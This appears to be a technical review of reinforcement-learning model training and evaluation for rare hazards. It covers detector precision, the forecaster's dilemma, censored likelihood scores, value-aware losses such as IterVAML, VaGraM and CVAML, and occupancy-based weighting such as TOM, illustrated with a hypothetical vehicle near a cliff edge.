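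Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues (2026), in *VZCrash*, collected 735,000 harsh-driving events, such as hard braking and sudden jolts, from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours. They confirmed 143 crashes, about one per 5,100 harmless events. On this data, a detector with 86% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would catch 123 crashes and raise 7,349 false alarms, so only 1.6% of its alarms would be real. That is below the 2% threshold, so the vehicle on the plateau should ignore the detector's alarms.

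AUROC can hide this problem. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 still ranks 1% of the harmless events, about 7,350 here, above the average crash.

A simple rule based on peak acceleration did much better than the imagined detector. At 75% recall, it raised 780 false alarms, a rate of about 0.1%, but its *precision*, the share of alarms that were real, was only 12%. At the same recall, a neural network trained on the full dataset raised 10 false alarms and had a precision of 91.5%.

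Precision depends on how common hazards are, so a test set enriched with hazards overstates it. The best model's *average precision* (precision averaged over levels of recall) was 97.5% on the VZCrash test set, where crashes made up about 16% of events, but around 86% on the 735,000 events. Even that may be too high, because Bianconcini and colleagues checked only the 1,000 events that their models scored highest, so they would not have counted a crash that every model missed. These detectors classify recorded events instead of predicting future ones, but the same arithmetic applies to a dynamics model's warnings.

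### The forecaster's dilemma

A model that predicts a fall at every step has perfect recall. Any score computed only on falls, including average prediction error, has a similar flaw because it doesn't count false alarms. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, which Lerch and colleagues call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

They used simulated outcomes to show that scoring only the largest outcomes can favor a worse forecaster. The outcomes were drawn from a normal distribution whose mean changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean and predicts it. An "extremist" also knows the mean but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. The effect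 is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict and disappears when they are easy to predict.

Scoring only extreme outcomes can also mislead in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters, the rankings changed, and all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

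Choosing test cases by the models' predictions can also reward forecasts that differ from a model's best estimate. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only in hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. The second system has access to the first one's forecast before issuing its own. It can therefore forecast exactly 20 mm whenever that number is likely to score better than the first forecast, even if its own best estimate is lower.

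Evaluators of a dynamics model can avoid these problems by selecting test cases based on state and action. For example, they might score every step within five metres of the cliff edge, whether or not the vehicle fell. The true probabilities are still the best possible prediction on that subset because the selection, like input weights, depends only on the state and action.

### A weighted score that rewards honesty

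A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. Log loss and the Brier score are proper. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters then get the best expected result by shifting their probabilities toward the heavily weighted outcomes, which is the same distortion that outcome weights produce in training. An evaluator who uses the same outcome weights for training and testing will therefore reward the distortion.

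The *censored likelihood score*, which Lerch and colleagues credit to Diks and colleagues, emphasizes hazards and stays proper. For a predicted density $q$, an outcome $s'$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{CSL}(q,s') = -w(s')\log q(s') - \bigl(1-w(s')\bigr)\log\left(1-\int w(z)\,q(z)\,dz\right)$$

Let $w$ be 1 for drops of more than half a metre, which count as falls, and 0 for everything else. If the vehicle falls, the score is the ordinary log loss on the size of the drop, so lower is better. If it does not fall, the score depends only on the total probability that the model gave to not falling, and ignores how the model divided that probability among smaller outcomes such as bumps. The score therefore emphasizes hazards while still penalizing false alarms.

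If the true risk of a fall is 1% and the score considers only whether the vehicle falls, a model that predicts 1% has an expected log loss of 0.056, while one that predicts 9.2% has 0.119 (lower is better). If only the falls were scored, the exaggerating model would do better, with a loss of 2.4 against 4.6. The censored score avoided this problem in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. With the weight on the top 5% of outcomes, it gave the honest forecaster 0.164 and the one that exaggerated extremes 2.205.

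A proper score can still be inadequate. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, point out that a related score, the conditional likelihood, is proper but ignores the total probability of the region of interest. It would test the predicted depth of falls but not their predicted frequency.

Many dynamics models output a single predicted state, for which the censored score is undefined. Taggart splits squared error into two parts at a chosen level $a$, such as a drop of half a metre. The part for large drops is zero when both the prediction $x$ and the outcome $y$ are below $a$, and equals the usual $(y-x)^2$ when both are above it. A missed hazard adds $(y-a)^2$, and a false alarm adds $(x-a)^2 + 2(x-a)(a-y)$. Predicting the true mean minimizes the expected total, so a model cannot lower it by exaggerating drops.

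Statisticians disagree about how much such scores help in practice. Lerch and colleagues note that if one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test for telling them apart uses the full likelihood, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A weighted score discards some of that information. In their simulations, weighted scores did not consistently beat unweighted ones, even in a simulation designed to favour them. When a sample contained no outcomes beyond the threshold, the censored score ranked whichever forecast gave such outcomes the lower probability as better. On a test set without falls, the model that gives falls the lowest probability would therefore score best.

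Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations left out the case weighted scores are designed for, where one forecast is better in the region of interest and worse elsewhere. They show that the optimal test compares censored likelihoods if the evaluator does not care about performance elsewhere. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, writes that weighted scores may detect fewer differences between forecasts, but that those they do detect are easier to interpret.

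Reweighting a dynamics model often creates the situation that Holzmann and Klar describe, because the model may predict hazards better but ordinary transitions less accurately. A censored score could reveal the improvement on hazards that overall log loss could hide. But the warning from Lerch and colleagues still applies, so the test data must contain enough hazards.

### Judging a model by its decisions

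Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a world model by the decisions it supports if developers present it as a decision-making tool. They arrange the evidence on a ladder from L0 (whether a generated video looks real) to L7 (whether using the model improves real decisions). Average error on recorded data, which is L1, measures how well the model predicts what happened after the logged actions. But planning requires predicting what would happen after other actions, and tests of that begin at L4.

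Visual measures can fail to detect that a model has predicted the wrong outcome. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded robot actions in seven world models and compared the results with real footage, in which about 40% of the attempts had failed. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model shows a successful grasp. The strongest model on one robot scored 73 out of 100 for keeping the arm and objects in the right place over full episodes, but 60 for predicting the right physical result. Duan and colleagues also warn that background pixels can dominate whole-image measures and hide errors where the gripper touches the object.

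*WorldArena* (2026) combined 16 video measures into one score. Across models, the score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos but only 0.360 with success when the models planned a robot's actions. The planning correlation is imprecise because it comes from six models. In a separate test, two world models stood in for a simulator, and both overestimated how often robot policies would succeed. *WorldArena* suggests that the world models had partly overfitted to successful runs, which would be a serious fault in a model meant to predict hazards.

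*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to visual measures. People rated simulated robot runs from 0 to 3 against the real ones, and measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with the ratings. However, the rating scale gives an extra point for good visual quality whether or not the outcome is right, so part of this correlation comes from the scale itself. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with the ratings, partly because a completely static video scores well on it.

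Another approach is to carry out the behaviour shown in a generated video. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converts generated videos into robot actions, runs those actions in a simulator, and finds that realistic videos do not always lead to successful actions. *RoboProbe* (2026) cautions that a failure may come from the software that extracts the actions, not from the world model.

Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the *exploitability gap*. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that an optimizer finds using the model, the gap is

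$$\text{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the return the model predicts and $J$ is the real return. Suppose the model predicts no risk on a stretch of the cliff track where the real risk is 5%. The planner expects to gain 2 points over the detour but loses 3 on average, a gap of 5. This measure suits missed hazards because the optimizer seeks them out. In the roughly forty most relevant papers they surveyed, Yu and colleagues found essentially none that reported it.

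The gap does not detect excessive caution. With the weighted model in the table, the vehicle takes the detour every time, and if the model predicts the detour's return correctly, its gap is zero. The vehicle still earns 1.2 points less per trip than it would with the accurate model, so evaluators need to report the real return as well.

Real return is expensive to measure on physical robots, and it also depends on the planner and the reward model. For laboratories that cannot afford many trials, Yu and colleagues suggest at least running the plans the model rates highest and recording whether they succeed.

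## Losses weighted by the value function

Many agents use a dynamics model for one calculation. To judge an action, they add its immediate reward to the discounted value of the states it may lead to:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]$$

This calculation is a *Bellman update*. Suppose an agent knows the reward and the value function $V$, but uses a model $p_\theta$ in place of the true dynamics $p$. Its estimate is then off by

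$$\gamma\,\bigl\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[V(s')]\,\bigr\rvert$$

A loss weighted by the value function penalizes a model error only as far as the error changes the predicted value. The loss does not include the distance between the predicted state and the real one.

Suppose the value of a position on the plateau changes by 0.1 per metre on open ground, but drops by 50 per metre over the last two metres before the edge, from about 0 to −100, the value of having fallen. If the model places the vehicle one metre too far from the edge, the predicted value is wrong by 0.1 on open ground and by 50 near the edge. The squared position error is 1 in both places.

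### From VAML to MuZero

Nobody knows the value function before the agent has learned it. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, handled this with *value-aware model learning* (VAML), which assumes the worst. Out of a set $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions that the planner might use, the loss takes the one for which the model does most badly:

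$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\left[\;\sup_{V\in\mathcal{F}}\,\bigl\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[V(s')]\,\bigr\rvert^2\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is a distribution over states and actions, usually that of the data.

The choice of $\mathcal{F}$ determines which errors the loss emphasizes. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, however inaccurate. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function whose slope never exceeds some number $C$, the loss at each state and action equals $C^2W_1^2$, according to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Here $W_1$ is the average distance that probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. With this $\mathcal{F}$, a one-metre error produces a loss of $C^2$ both in the open and at the cliff edge, so the hazard gets no extra weight.

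Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the agent's current estimate $V_k$. This version, IterVAML, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl\lvert\,V_k(s'_i)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[V_k(s')]\,\Bigr\rvert^2$$

The agent fits the model to $V_k$, uses the model for one Bellman update to get $V_{k+1}$, and then refits the model. In each round, the model needs to be accurate for only one value function, the current $V_k$.

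The loss is still an average over the data, but rarity matters much less. If one logged step in 1,000 ends in a fall and the model misses it, the value error is 100, which adds 10 to the average loss once squared. A one-metre error on each of the other 999 steps adds about 0.01 in total. However, large penalties loosen Farahmand's bound on the model's value error. The bound has one term for the limits of the model class and another for the limits of the data, and the data term grows with the square of the largest possible value.

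Grimm and colleagues' principle of *value equivalence* is a definition, not a loss. As Yu and colleagues state it, two models are equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. A model with zero IterVAML loss is value-equivalent to the real environment for the single function $V_k$. Adding functions and policies rules out more models, until only the true dynamics remain. Hazards make the choice of sets important, because a model can be equivalent to the real plateau for every policy that stays inland and still be wrong about the cliff track.

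MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains the model and the value function with the same loss. In its one-step form, the loss is

$$\Bigl(V(\hat{s}')-\bigl[\,r'+\gamma V_{\text{target}}(s'')\,\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

where $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted next state, $r'$ is the reward the agent actually received on the following step, $s''$ is the state it reached after that, and $V_{\text{target}}$ is a lagged copy of the value function. IterVAML compares the predicted value with $V(s')$ and adjusts only the model. MuZero compares it with an observed reward plus a later value, and adjusts both. Its states are learned representations, so they need not resemble anything the agent observes.

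### Why the plain losses failed

Simpler uses of the idea did not match MuZero's success. *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* (Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues, 2020) combined value-aware losses with actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). Maximum likelihood often performed better and needed less computation. The paper concluded that value-aware models, despite their theoretical guarantees, do not ensure better performance on tasks with continuous states and actions.

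Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, independently got the same negative result. When they put value-aware losses into an existing algorithm, SLBO, the agents learned only the easy tasks (cartpole, a pendulum and a two-link swing-up). The researchers attributed this to stale values, because SLBO updates the model many times before it retrains the value function. Each update changes the model's correct value function, so the model is soon training against values that belong to an older version of it.

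Their remedy was to refit the value function at intervals during model training, using trajectories from the model itself. With this change, value-aware losses beat plain maximum likelihood on most tasks in SLBO. This comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because the original SLBO adds a smoothness term to maximum likelihood and did about as well as the value-aware version. In a second algorithm, MBPO, value-aware losses roughly matched maximum likelihood on several tasks without beating it, and policies trained with them got very little reward on the four-legged Ant robot and half-cheetah.

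Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two further causes. First, IterVAML evaluates the value function at whatever state the model predicts. Early in training, that state may be far from any data, where the value function has not been fitted and its output is meaningless. Second, many states share the same value, so on the plateau a model could predict that the vehicle jumps 80 metres along the cliff, at a constant distance from the edge, and have zero loss. When the value function changes, that prediction becomes badly wrong, and gradient descent may fail to correct it.

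They observed this on a simulated pendulum. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units reached a low IterVAML loss for the first value function, then diverged once they updated that function. It had learned to predict states that the pendulum cannot reach. A linear model trained with the same loss stayed stable, which may explain why the problem did not appear in the early theory, developed for simple function classes.

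### VaGraM

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues' alternative, *VaGraM* (value-gradient weighted model loss), uses only the slope of the value function at states in the data. It assumes that the prediction $\hat{s}'=f_\theta(s,a)$ lands near the real next state $s'$. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

$$V(\hat{s}')\approx V(s')+\nabla V(s')^{\top}(\hat{s}'-s')$$

In the IterVAML loss, the two copies of $V(s')$ cancel:

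$$\bigl(V(s')-V(\hat{s}')\bigr)^2\approx\bigl(\nabla V(s')^{\top}(\hat{s}'-s')\bigr)^2$$

Training no longer needs the value of any state outside the data, but errors in different state variables can still cancel. If value rises by 1 per metre both northward and eastward, a prediction that is 100 metres too far north and 100 metres too far west has zero loss.

To prevent this, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues used the inequality $(\sum_j x_j)^2\le n\sum_j x_j^2$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. It replaces the squared sum with a sum of squares. Leaving out the constant $n$, the loss for one transition is

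$$\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\right)^{2}\bigl(\hat{s}'_j-s'_j\bigr)^2$$

This is ordinary squared error, with each variable's term multiplied by the squared slope of the value function in that variable. In the example, the loss is now 20,000. If no slope is exactly zero, only a perfect prediction gives zero loss.

VaGraM's weight is both a component weight and an outcome weight, because it differs between state variables and depends on the state the agent actually reached.

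The main tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with MBPO as the learning algorithm. With MBPO's usual networks of four layers and 200 units per layer, VaGraM and maximum likelihood did equally well. When the researchers cut the networks to two layers of 64 units, maximum likelihood could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while VaGraM kept almost all of its original return. Part of that gap came from the baseline's probabilistic output, since small deterministic networks trained on plain squared error did better than the probabilistic ones, though still worse than VaGraM.

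They then added state variables that had their own complicated dynamics and no effect on the robot. Both methods handled five of these distractors. With 15, VaGraM earned significantly more reward because the learned value function had a small slope in most of the distractor variables. With 20, neither method could consistently keep the robot upright. The weights helped only when the network could not fit everything, as expected from the earlier argument about capacity.

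Results on other robots are mixed. The original results contained a bug. In the corrected runs, VaGraM matched maximum likelihood on half-cheetah and a two-legged walker but was unstable on Ant, where the value function's slope varied enormously between data points. Normalizing the value network fixed the instability on Ant but made performance on half-cheetah much worse. A cruder scheme, which scaled each transition's whole error by the inverse of its value, failed even on the pendulum.

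### The weights at the cliff edge

If the value function's slope is 0.1 per metre in the open and 50 per metre at the edge, VaGraM's weights are 0.01 and 2,500, a ratio of 250,000. A one-centimetre error at the edge then adds as much to the loss as a five-metre error in the open. This seems to be what a designer would want, since nobody had to label the edge as dangerous.

The ratio is so large that a few transitions can dominate the loss. If 10 of 10,000 logged transitions end in the steep strip, they carry 99.6% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 10. A small network would fit those 10 closely and the other 9,990 poorly.

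Voelcker, Liao and colleagues also had to deal with extreme slopes, and clipped the length of the gradient at its 95th percentile. On the plateau, only 0.1% of transitions end in the strip, so the 95th percentile is 0.1, the slope of open ground. Clipping would therefore cut the ratio from 250,000:1 to 1:1. Steep slopes were presumably more common in their experiments than on the plateau. When a hazard makes up less than 5% of the data, clipping can remove most of the emphasis the method is supposed to supply.

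Even without clipping, the method fails if the value function does not yet reflect the hazard. If the vehicle has never fallen, or the critic has not yet fit the few falls in the log, the value slope at the edge is 0.1 and the weight is 0.01, the same as everywhere else.

Weighting the model's loss by the value function can be circular, because the value function may itself depend on the model's predictions. Agents like MBPO train the value function largely on transitions that the model generates. If the model predicts level ground beyond the edge of a cliff, the generated data contain no falls, the value function stays flat, and the weighted loss never pushes the model to correct its predictions at the edge.

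Several measures partly address this problem. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues trained the value function on real data at first and phased in model-generated data over 40,000 steps, up to 95%. Many MuZero-style agents add an ordinary prediction loss, which lets the model learn transitions before the value estimates are accurate. If the designers supply the penalty for a fall as a known reward function, a few logged falls are enough to start the process. None of these measures helps if the log contains no falls. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which studies world models written as computer code, makes this point about the environment's rules, which no reweighting of a loss can recover from a sample that contains no instance of them.

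VaGraM also fails if the value function correctly gives falling a low value but is flat beyond the edge. The vehicle's exact position doesn't matter after it falls, so every state beyond the edge has a value of −100 and a slope of zero. VaGraM uses the slope at the state the vehicle reached, so a logged fall gets a weight of zero, however many falls the log contains.

This weighting distorts the prediction at a crumbling edge. Suppose a step into the strip ends in a fall half the time and on solid ground otherwise. The steps that end on solid ground have a weight of 2,500, and the falls have a weight of zero. With weighted squared error, the model therefore learns the mean of the safe outcomes alone and predicts solid ground every time.

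Voelcker, Liao and colleagues note that the loss ignores a variable wherever the value function has zero slope in it, but say that in practice this rarely happens at more than a few points. Rare hazards, however, may occur only at those few points. A small nonzero slope also weakens the loss. At 0.01 per metre, a fall would count for a hundredth as much as a transition in the open.

IterVAML avoids this problem because it directly compares the values of the predicted and actual next states. If the model predicts safe ground and the vehicle falls, the value error is 100. The Taylor expansion loses that information in exchange for stability, and it relies on predictions being close to the truth, which they are not when the model misses a fall. However, IterVAML can also miss this error if the reward for the falling step already includes the penalty and the episode then ends. In that case the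 fallen state has a value of 0, about the same as safe ground, so the value loss is small whether or not the model predicts the fall. Only the reward model can then capture the fall.

### Models that predict probabilities

A risk of falling calls for a model that outputs probabilities, and here the usual value-aware losses have a flaw. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, call a training loss *uncalibrated* if minimizing it can select a wrong model even when a right one is available. (This is a different sense of the word from agreement between probabilities and frequencies.) IterVAML with an exact expectation over the model's predictions is calibrated. In practice, programmers usually draw a sample $\hat{s}'$ from the model instead, and the expected loss becomes

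$$\text{IterVAML loss}+\operatorname{Var}_{p_\theta}\bigl(V(\hat{s}')\bigr)$$

The extra term penalizes uncertainty about value in the model's predictions. It comes from randomness in the model, so it disappears when the model is deterministic, even if the environment is random.

For a hazard, the effect can be total. Let the true chance of a fall be $p$, let the model predict $q$, and let a fall be worth −100 and safe ground 0. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the model, the expected loss with one sample is

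$$10{,}000\,\bigl[(q-p)^2+q(1-q)\bigr]=10{,}000\,\bigl[p^2+q(1-2p)\bigr]$$

For any $p$ below 50%, this loss is lowest at $q=0$, so a model that chooses only between these two outcomes learns that falls never happen. Averaging over more samples weakens the effect slowly. At a true risk of 5%, the model still predicts zero with 10 samples per prediction, and 2.6% with 20. Putting an outcome weight on falls has the opposite effect, making the model overestimate the risk.

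The model can generate any number of samples, so Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance from two or more samples and subtracting it. They call the corrected loss *calibrated VAML* (CVAML) and prove that it is calibrated.

MuZero's loss has a second problem, which remains even with a perfect model. The loss pulls the value of a sampled prediction toward the return that followed the real transition, even though the prediction and the real transition may be different outcomes of the same step. At the crumbling edge, the model may sample a fall on a step where the logged vehicle stayed up. The loss then raises the value of falling. If the risk is 5% and the value function learns about these states only from this loss, fallen and safe states both end up with a value of −5, so the value function no longer distinguishes them. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues therefore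 recommend CVAML for the model and a standard value-learning loss for the value function.

In tests on 1,000 small random environments, with models too simple to represent the dynamics fully, CVAML gave the most accurate values in all but the nearly deterministic environments. Further tests used seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks. On the humanoid tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved returns, and correcting the IterVAML-style loss made less difference. The correction had little effect on the dog tasks.

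Those runs also support a more favorable view of IterVAML than the earlier one. With a latent model, which predicts learned features instead of raw states, IterVAML trained stably and matched or outperformed MuZero's loss. However, the humanoid tasks still needed an added loss for predicting the next features.

Many practical systems avoid the variance problem by using deterministic models. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model always gives the correct expected value, even in a random environment. That is enough for one-step decisions but of little use for warnings. If a step carries a 5% risk of a fall, its expected value is −5, and a deterministic model can match this by predicting that the vehicle will stop ten centimetres inside the two-metre strip. The planner then gets the correct value, but an alarm triggered by predicted falls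 never goes off, so hazard recall is zero.

### Recent world models

The latent version of *FlowMPC* (2026), which addresses robot manipulation, uses reward and value losses to help shape the representation in which its world model makes predictions. It rolls the model forward over the planning horizon and applies these losses at each predicted step, with less weight on later steps. A separate loss still requires the predicted features to match the real ones. In the version that works on raw states, the networks train separately, and value does not influence the dynamics model.

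*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) suggests multiplying a multi-step probability score by the size of the local value gradient, as a probabilistic counterpart to VaGraM. Evaluating the gradient at the current state keeps a proper score proper, but evaluating it at the observed next state makes the score improper because the weight then depends on the outcome.

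*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also assigns values to predicted successors, but uses those values to train the policy and critic of a language-model agent. The world model trains on ordinary prediction of the next observation. Success on household tasks in a text environment rose from 63.5% to 87.5%.

They took pairs of actions available in the same state and estimated which was more likely to lead to success. The critic, a learned value function, ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs where its two values were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three trials and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. Such a critic might therefore identify a cliff once its training data include one, but small differences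 between its values would make unreliable weights.

### Prediction of critical events

Hardly any of this work shows whether hazard prediction improved. Modhe et al. and both Voelcker papers report returns and, in small problems, errors in value, but not hazard recall or false alarms. Return in Hopper depends on not falling over, but a higher return could come from better prediction of either falls or ordinary hopping.

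Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, did measure error at critical events separately, though the event was a key pickup and not a hazard. In their gridworld, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables affect the task. A model trained on 12,000 random moves had rarely seen a pickup. When the agent picked up the key, the model put the "carrying" variable at 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door, so it predicted that every plan through the door would fail. The planner never succeeded with this model, but it succeeded 97% of the time with other models that had the same average error.

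They then trained models on 20,000 more balanced transitions and changed the weights in the loss.

| Training loss | Planning success | Error, all variables | Error, relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| More weight on pickup and door events | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| More weight on relevant variables | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Irrelevant variables dropped | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.102 | 0.011 |

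Weighting the events cut the error threefold and also lowered the overall error, but the gain in success is within the margin of error. Weighting the relevant variables made the model much more accurate about them but halved the success rate. Wang, Fan and Huang explain that the model that dropped the irrelevant variables made multi-step predictions that drifted away from the states it had trained on. VaGraM also gives irrelevant variables little weight but did not have this problem, perhaps because MBPO uses only short rollouts and VaGraM sets its weights separately for each transition.

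Wang, Fan and Huang gave all of these models information about which variables were relevant, which they had because they built the environment and could compute its optimal value function exactly. They also tried to estimate relevance from data, by fitting a value function to a learned model and measuring how much its output changed when they perturbed each variable, but this failed. An engineer without the true value function would have to use a similar method.

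## Importance weights that follow the policy

Another group of methods weights errors by how often the current policy visits the states where they occur, rather than by their effect on the predicted value. Agents such as MBPO train the model on the whole replay buffer, including data from old policies, but use it to simulate only the newest policy.

*Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car on a road through rocky terrain. Early policies act almost at random and mostly drive over the rocks, where the dynamics are complicated. Once the car has learned to stay on the road, a model that weights all data equally still uses much of its capacity to model driving over the rocks.

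Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in MBPO on simulated robots in *Live in the Moment*. The model's error was higher on 1,000 transitions from the current policy than on data from all past policies. Training the model to convergence at several checkpoints did not clearly reduce its error on new data, so the gap did not come from stopping training too early.

### The occupancy ratio and the return bound

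The *occupancy* of a policy is how often it visits each state and action, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\bigl[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\bigr]$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to 1. If $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of the data at that state and action, the importance weight is

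$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

If a slope makes up 2% of the data but 6% of the policy's visits, its transitions get a weight of 3. This weight depends only on the input, so it changes the learned model only if the model is too small, there is too little data or training is too short.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, prove a bound that justifies this weight. Let $J$ be the policy's expected discounted return times $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the scale of one step's reward. Then

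$$\lvert J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{model}}\rvert \le \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\bigl[w(s,a)\,K(s,a)\bigr]}$$

Here $K$ is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and are zero only when the distributions match. The first compares the true next-state probabilities with the model's, and the second compares the logging policy's action probabilities in the next state with the current policy's.

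The bound assumes that rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, and that the data follow the logging policy's occupancy and cover every state-action pair the current policy reaches. With the policy held fixed, only the first divergence depends on the model, and minimizing its weighted average is the same as maximizing weighted log-likelihood. This bound averages error over the policy's visits, rather than using the worst error in any state as the simulation lemma did, so errors elsewhere do not affect it.

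Yang and colleagues' algorithm, AMPL, learns from a fixed dataset. It repeatedly estimates the weights for the current policy, refits the model with them, and improves the policy inside the model. Wei and colleagues report that AMPL beat several leading offline algorithms on most of a standard set of robot datasets, and that the weights in the model's loss were crucial to this result.

### Weighting by distance from a good trajectory

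Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler weight that requires no occupancies:

$$w = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

where $d^*$ is a transition's distance from the nearest of 200 points on an expert trajectory, and $c$ is a constant. They drew 25 million transitions uniformly from the whole state-action space of cartpole and sorted them by this distance. From these they built training sets of 10 to 2,500 transitions, some confined to a narrow band around the expert trajectory and others spread over nearly the whole space. They then ran 100 trials of the PETS planner with and without the weights.

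The weights improved reward when the training set was small, but made results more variable when it was large. Reward fell when all the training data lay very close to the expert trajectory. Lambert and colleagues explain that the planner samples its actions at random, so it strays from the trajectory and needs a model that is still accurate nearby. They call the method impractical when nobody knows the best trajectory in advance.

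They also considered weighting each transition by its reward, which would need no expert. But this would fit the model mainly to states near the goal and neglect the steps that lead there.

On the plateau, weighting by distance would make transitions near the cliff count for very little. If the best route runs ten metres inland and one metre counts as one unit of distance, a transition at the edge gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of one on the route.

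### Transition Occupancy Matching

Ma and colleagues' method, *Transition Occupancy Matching* (TOM), computes the weights from the agent's own data. It extends occupancy to whole transitions: $d^\pi(s,a,s')$ is how often the policy experiences a particular transition. The method starts from a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's real return:

$$\log J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_{\text{model}}}\bigl[\log R(s,a)\bigr] - D_f\bigl(d^\pi_{\text{model}}\,\Vert\,d^\pi_{\text{real}}\bigr) + C$$

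where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is a constant and $D_f$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions. Ordinary policy training in the model raises the first term. Model training shrinks the second, by making the policy experience the same transitions in the model as in reality. The logarithm requires positive rewards, so the plateau's penalties would first need a constant added to them.

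Measuring that difference directly would mean running the policy in the model for many steps, with errors building up along the way. TOM avoids this by working only with the replay buffer:

1. A classifier learns to distinguish the current policy's transitions from the rest of the buffer. If $c$ is the probability it gives to "current policy", then $\rho = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$ estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. The last 1,000 transitions stand in for the current policy.
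2. A second network, $Q$, learns from $\rho$ how relevant each state and action is. Its training enforces a consistency condition: a policy can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from another state.
3. Each transition gets a weight $g\bigl(\rho + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')] - Q(s,a)\bigr)$, where $g$ is an increasing function that depends on the choice of $D_f$.
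4. The model trains by maximum likelihood on transitions drawn in proportion to their weights. Simulated rollouts also start from states drawn this way.

The true dynamics cancel in the exact ratio, leaving a weight that depends only on the model's input. TOM's estimate also depends on the next state $s'$, through both the classifier and $Q$. Where it gives different weights to different outcomes of the same action, it will distort the model's probabilities, as any weight that depends on the outcome does.

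Ma and colleagues first tested TOM on a toy version of the road and rocks, with a linear model that could fit the road but not the rocks. The data combined random driving over the whole map with a few expert trajectories, one of which represented the current policy. TOM put high weights on the road and earned far more reward than unweighted training.

They then put TOM into MBPO and ran it on five simulated robots, with four random seeds each. TOM did best overall on four of the five, and on Humanoid, the most difficult, it earned at least 60% more reward than plain MBPO. These figures are the best average return reached so far in each run, so a policy that later got worse would keep its earlier score.

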